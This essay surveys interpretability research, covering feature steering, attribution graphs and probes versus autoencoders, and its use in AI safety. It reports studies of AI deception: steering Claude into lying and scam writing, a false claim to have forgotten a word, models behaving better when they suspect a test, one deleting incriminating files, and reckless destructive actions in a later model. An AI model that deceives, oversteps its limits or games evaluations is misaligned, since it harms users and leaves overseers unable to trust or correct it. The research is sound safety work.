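A third code feature is better evidence that features take part in computation than the Golden Gate Bridge feature is. A direction that only made words about bridges more likely could also make a model talk constantly about a bridge. The code feature fires on functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another function that adds. Templeton and colleagues switched it on while asking Claude what a short program that multiplied 1 by 2 would print. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

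### Steering compared with simpler methods

None of this shows that features are the best way to control a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing autoencoder features. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

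Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (out of 2) | Detection (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
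| Autoencoder feature, by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to find a direction. It takes the average of the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. It beat the autoencoder features at both tasks, but asking the model to mention the concept steered it far better than either method.

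Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' poor results partly to bad labels, which often describe single words and miss broader concepts. The last row supports this for detection, where choosing the feature from labelled examples removed most of the gap, but the same change did not improve steering.

Templeton and colleagues had found a different result in a small comparison. They took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and built directions for the same cases by subtraction, using a few example texts. These directions worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. *AxBench* gave its methods 144 examples per concept, which may explain much of the difference, though the models and scoring also differed. If so, features would be most useful when examples are scarce or when nobody has thought of the concept in advance.

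In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted *AxBench*. They took posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and relabelled features by matching each one to the tags users had given the posts on which it fires. The best-matched features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Some of the gain came from picking better features, because the chosen ones beat random ones even when both kept their old labels. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a controlled form of damage to the model. They think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a label is right, which is also what Templeton and colleagues mainly used it for.

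### How much of the model the features cover

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is in the training data. The team checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a feature if it appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

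The team thinks it may be orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. With its current methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. However, other features can sometimes supply the information that a missing feature would represent. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

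Olah told Lex Fridman that even large models seem to be "substantially explained" by linear features. A few minutes later he compared autoencoders to telescopes that show only a very small fraction of the stars, and called the rest a kind of dark matter. Both remarks can be true if a few common features account for most of the variance, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. So "substantially" fairly describes the 65% figure, but that figure measures how well the features reconstruct the activations, not how many of the model's concepts researchers have found or understood.

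### From features to computation

Olah's ultimate goal is to use features to understand what a model computes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a first attempt, using the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". To find which features contributed to this answer, the team set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and Bryant's team, the Lakers.

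These features are hard to find by looking for the most active ones. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. Strongly active features often concern details of the wording.

Removing features one by one is slow because each removal requires a new run of the model. A faster estimate, called attribution, is fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · g), where the gradient g is the direction in which a small change to x would most increase the preference for "Sacramento". Attribution is large only if the feature is active and its direction dᵢ affects the answer. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten whose removal had the largest effect.

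When the researchers instead asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The researchers call the Sacramento example "somewhat cherry-picked", and they found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts. Even when the method works, it lists intermediate results in one layer without showing how the model gets from one to the next.

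Olah read the car detector's connections from the weights, but superposition makes that harder for these features. If a later feature reads the residual stream with weights w, its apparent connection to an earlier feature i is w · dᵢ, and many of these numbers are misleading. In the earlier example of three arrows 120° apart, if a later feature depends only on the first, then w is the first arrow and the apparent connections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Olah calls the last two interference weights. They don't exist in the upstairs model, and appear only because three features share two dimensions. They do little harm while the model runs, since the features are rarely active together, but a researcher looking at the weights between millions of features can't easily tell them from real connections. This was one reason the team used attribution, which ignores every feature that is inactive on the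 prompt.

Anthropic took this further in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. The researchers use a transcoder instead of an autoencoder. It learns to imitate a block of neurons, using sparse features to predict the block's output from its input. Their transcoder has 30 million features across all layers.

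For a given prompt, the researchers replace the model's neurons with these features. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and add error terms to correct for the transcoder's errors. With the attention patterns and error terms held fixed, each feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a constant. The researchers represent this as an attribution graph, with features as nodes and effects as edges. They remove the minor parts and group related features by hand.

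One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

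Another graph concerns a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Replacing them with a feature for "green" affected the last word only when the team did it at the line break. This suggests that the model picks a rhyme first and then writes a line that leads to it, although the team found such features in only about half the poems it studied.

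Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of the tests on internal features are weaker than they look, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at values that agree with the graph. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento". The method also cannot explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, because it copies the attention patterns.

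Attribution graphs are progress towards Olah's goal because they show steps in a production model and how those steps connect. But each graph covers a single prompt, while InceptionV1 applies the car circuit to every picture.

The method has spread beyond Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces the graphs for popular open-weight models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that take both images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *ADAG* (2026) automates that step by grouping related nodes and writing a description of each group. It works with different tracing methods, and its experiments use the model's own neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features.

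## Deception features and Olah's case for safety

Olah has two reasons for wanting to know what a model computes. One is that he finds neural networks beautiful. Evolution's simple rules produced all of biology, and he sees a similarly rich structure inside networks. Some people find networks disappointing because they come from simple rules and a lot of engineering, but Olah thinks this is like calling evolution boring because its rules are simple.

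The other reason is safety. People grow these systems instead of writing them, so they have no design to consult to find out what a model might do. Olah told Lex Fridman that what goes on inside them is "a very deep question for safety reasons".

### Why look inside

Olah did not explain in detail how understanding a model would make it safer, and Fridman and Amodei supplied most of that argument. Fridman worried that a highly intelligent model could deceive its operators about its intentions, and he asked whether Olah's methods could detect lying. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei explains that ordinary testing may not be enough because a deceptive model would try to behave well in tests. He compares such testing to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

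Anthropic's safety policy sorts models into levels with increasingly strict precautions. Earlier in the episode, Amodei had said that at the fourth level, the danger would come from the model itself as well as from people misusing it. In theory, such a model might escape any sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. Amodei would rather build the model properly from the start, or look inside it, verify its properties and keep correcting it until they are right.

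He also wants to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as an independent test. Suppose a lie detector measures one direction in the activations, and training penalizes the model whenever that direction is active. The model can avoid the penalty by lying less or by representing its lies along another direction. The detector gives the same reading in both cases, so it can no longer be used to check whether the model lies.

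These two wishes conflict. If developers look inside a model, change the training and look again, they select for models that pass the inspection, even if the training itself doesn't use a detector. The effect is much weaker than that of training on the detector directly, but it grows with every round.

Templeton and colleagues also hope for a "test set for safety", and add that the features would have to work on unfamiliar inputs. They were encouraged that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet carried over from text to images, and that many responded both to discussions of a concept and to examples of it. A dictionary that learned from discussions of deception might therefore also detect actual cases.

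### Features for lying and secrecy

Olah told Fridman that this work was at an early stage. His team had found a feature that fires for people lying and being deceptive, and when they forced it to activate, Claude started lying. Other features concerned withholding information, seeking power and coups. In one of the paper's examples, the team held a secrecy feature at five times its maximum and let Claude reason in writing before it answered. Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

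The texts that most strongly activate such features are mainly about people. The feature for "treacherous turns" activates on a passage about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market, and on one about prosecutors who break their word after a confession. The feature for biding one's time activates on stories of revenge. Templeton and colleagues are not surprised by this, since a model learns from many stories of betrayal.

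"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns that a model may know what a lie is, or even be able to tell one, without lying to its users. A feature that fires on a revenge story is evidence of knowledge, and steering is evidence of capability, though steering can also make a model do things it would otherwise refuse. Claude normally declined to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but with a scam feature set to ten times its maximum, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000. Neither kind of evidence shows how often Claude lies when nobody is steering it, and the paper says it does not show that any feature is useful for safety.

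Another experiment shows how easy it is to misread these features. The team asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and discarded features that also fired when they asked about the weather. The remaining features included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and one for people who say they are fine without meaning it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

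In the paper's main case study, Claude makes a false statement without steering. The team asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had. A transformer cannot do this, because the word stays in the conversation it is reading. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

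This suggests that Claude had the information it needed to answer truthfully. The example is a limited demonstration of lie detection because it rests on a single prompt and because an observer could not have predicted the answer from the conflict feature's activity alone. The feature was active before the false answer, and strengthening it led to the true one. Its activity might still have prompted someone to look more closely. The team also notes that it might not have thought to look for internal conflict in advance, which is an argument for a method that doesn't require researchers to choose the concept first.

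### Dark matter and organs

A deception feature is also little help against deception that the dictionary doesn't cover. Olah thinks researchers may never observe some of a network's "dark matter", either because their instruments will never be fine enough or because finding it would take too much computation. He said he thinks a lot about what that would mean for safety.

Inactive deception features do not prove that a model is honest, because the model could deceive someone using a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Claude, for example, could name London boroughs that had no feature in the largest dictionary. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and a new kind of deception would probably be rare in the text the dictionary learned from.

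Olah's other doubt is about scale. Mechanistic interpretability studies tiny parts of a network, while the questions he cares about most are about the behaviour of the whole. Claims about a few features and weights are easier to check, but someone who wants to know whether a model would betray its users still has "this ladder to climb" from these parts to the model's behaviour.

Olah compares the field to biology, where some people study molecules and others study cells, tissues or whole animals. So far, interpretability resembles microbiology, and he would like it to become more like anatomy. He wonders whether a network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system, a large structure whose role researchers could describe without listing every part. He thinks they can't look for these organs directly, largely because superposition hides them until researchers separate the small parts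 and work out how they connect. Ideally, researchers would then base their descriptions of the organs on what they know about the features, so that people could check those descriptions.

### AI systems that check AI systems

No team can read millions of features by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability, in which an AI model labels the features. Anthropic uses Claude for this. Olah says the labels are often true but too general to capture what is specific about a feature.

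Researchers also automate the scoring by testing how well a model can use a feature's label to predict how strongly the feature fires on other texts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warn that the average score can mislead. In a hypothetical dictionary of 100,000 features, 99,000 have a perfect score of 1 but each fires on only one token in 100,000, while the other 1,000 score 0 and each fires on half of all tokens. The average score is 0.99, although a typical token activates about one meaningful feature and 500 meaningless ones. Weighting each feature by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.002.

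Olah is "a little suspicious" of automated interpretability even when it works. This is partly because he wants humans to understand neural networks, and he likens himself to mathematicians who feel that a computer's proof doesn't count. He also makes a security argument from a famous talk about trusting compilers, the programs that turn source code into software. A compromised compiler can insert malware into the next compiler, so inspecting the new compiler's source code is not enough. Similarly, if people use a neural network to verify that neural networks are safe, the verifier may itself be unsafe and could give a deception feature a harmless label.

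Olah did not think this was a big concern in 2024, but he wondered whether people could trust very powerful AI systems to audit others. He said he might be rationalizing his wish for humans to understand the models. Steering is a partial safeguard, because a person can turn up a feature and read what the model writes without relying on the feature's label. But people can test only a tiny share of the features this way, and they would have to choose which ones.

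### A simpler detector

Smith and colleagues also tested whether autoencoder features help with the practical task of recognizing when a user intends harm. They compared the features with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation and then adds up the weighted activations. A probe takes little compute, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

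The team used Google's Gemma 2 9B model and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text meant to stop a model from refusing. Other prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

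Smith and colleagues expected features to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They found the opposite:

- The linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time.
- The best single feature did worse, and did not even fit the training prompts well.
- A combination of about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

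Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seems to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts.

The features did help the team notice that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to find such flaws and got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

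Smith and colleagues mention one study in which features were slightly better than linear probes at detecting attempts to misuse biology. They also cite work by Apollo Research on detecting deceptive behaviour, which is closer to Fridman's question, and in that work linear probes did better. The DeepMind team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. It still regards autoencoders as useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but suspects the field has invested too much in them.

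This result is serious evidence against the tool Olah relied on, but weaker evidence against his wider view. A linear probe is a direction in the activations, so the linear representation hypothesis would predict its success. Probes also need labelled examples, which are easy to collect for harmful requests but much harder to collect for a model that hides its aims in a new way. Features could still be valuable in that case, though it is also the hardest case in which to show that they work.

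### Interpretability in safety tests

Amodei remained optimistic about developing an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In his essay, he said he would bet strongly on getting there within five to ten years. Since he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

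As early evidence, he describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is a better test than steering because the investigators didn't know the flaw in advance. But it doesn't show that the tools were essential, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

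Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a more informative experiment. Researchers put the model in 100 invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested.

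They collected 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then suppressed each direction while the model worked through the situations, and repeated the experiment with two other sets of tests.

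| Test | Model said it might be a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random features never led to misbehaviour in the first test, so the increase was not simply due to disturbing the model. In one case, the model was working for a company that had shared secret techniques with students, and it deleted the incriminating files before an inspection. Without suppression, it had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test. This suggests that suspecting a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

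Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests, but is mostly genuine. As evidence, it notes that the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage tests. The sabotage comparison is convincing, but in the invented temptations the two models differ by only two or three situations out of 100. The researchers also can't rule out that the suppressed directions carry some information about ethics, or that suppression slightly damaged the model's reasoning.

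Anthropic has reported findings in later models that are closer to what Fridman had in mind. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model, with features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4a*, a companion summary of the alignment assessment, representations of concealment and manipulation were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicates the model is aware that these actions are transgressive.

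These findings matter because they reveal something that reading the model's reasoning would miss. But knowing about lies is still different from lying, and a model that understands a rule could represent a violation of it whether or not it means to hide anything. The findings are more persuasive than those from 2024 because the features fired during actual misbehaviour, without anyone artificially activating them.

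In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), a speech at the Vatican, Olah said that his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including states that work like joy, fear or grief. He said he did not know what this meant. He also said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked for informed critics outside the industry. This concern applies to the system cards too, because the company that sells the models also chooses which internal findings to publish.

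### Understanding or useful tests

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind results, and his team have since questioned how much reverse-engineering is needed for safety. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reviews their proposal to judge interpretability tools by their performance on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment fits this approach well because the researchers needed only directions that roughly captured the model's representation of being tested, not an explanation of how it recognizes a test. Even simple subtraction could supply such directions.

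The review supports the proposal but reads too much into the result when it says the experiment replaced a suspicious 0% with "a more believable 8%". The researchers chose the suppression strength to produce large effects, and 8–9% was the highest result from 14 directions. It shows that the 0% depended partly on the model's suspicion, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real situations.

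The review also criticizes the proposal for not explaining how researchers would notice if a task stopped reflecting the safety problem it stands for. Something like this had already happened with the invented temptations. They were supposed to show how Claude would behave in real situations, but the perfect score partly reflected its ability to recognize tests. Researchers could suspect this fairly easily because Claude usually said it thought it was being tested. If a model didn't state such suspicions, researchers would have to find them in its activations, which would require some of the understanding Olah is after.
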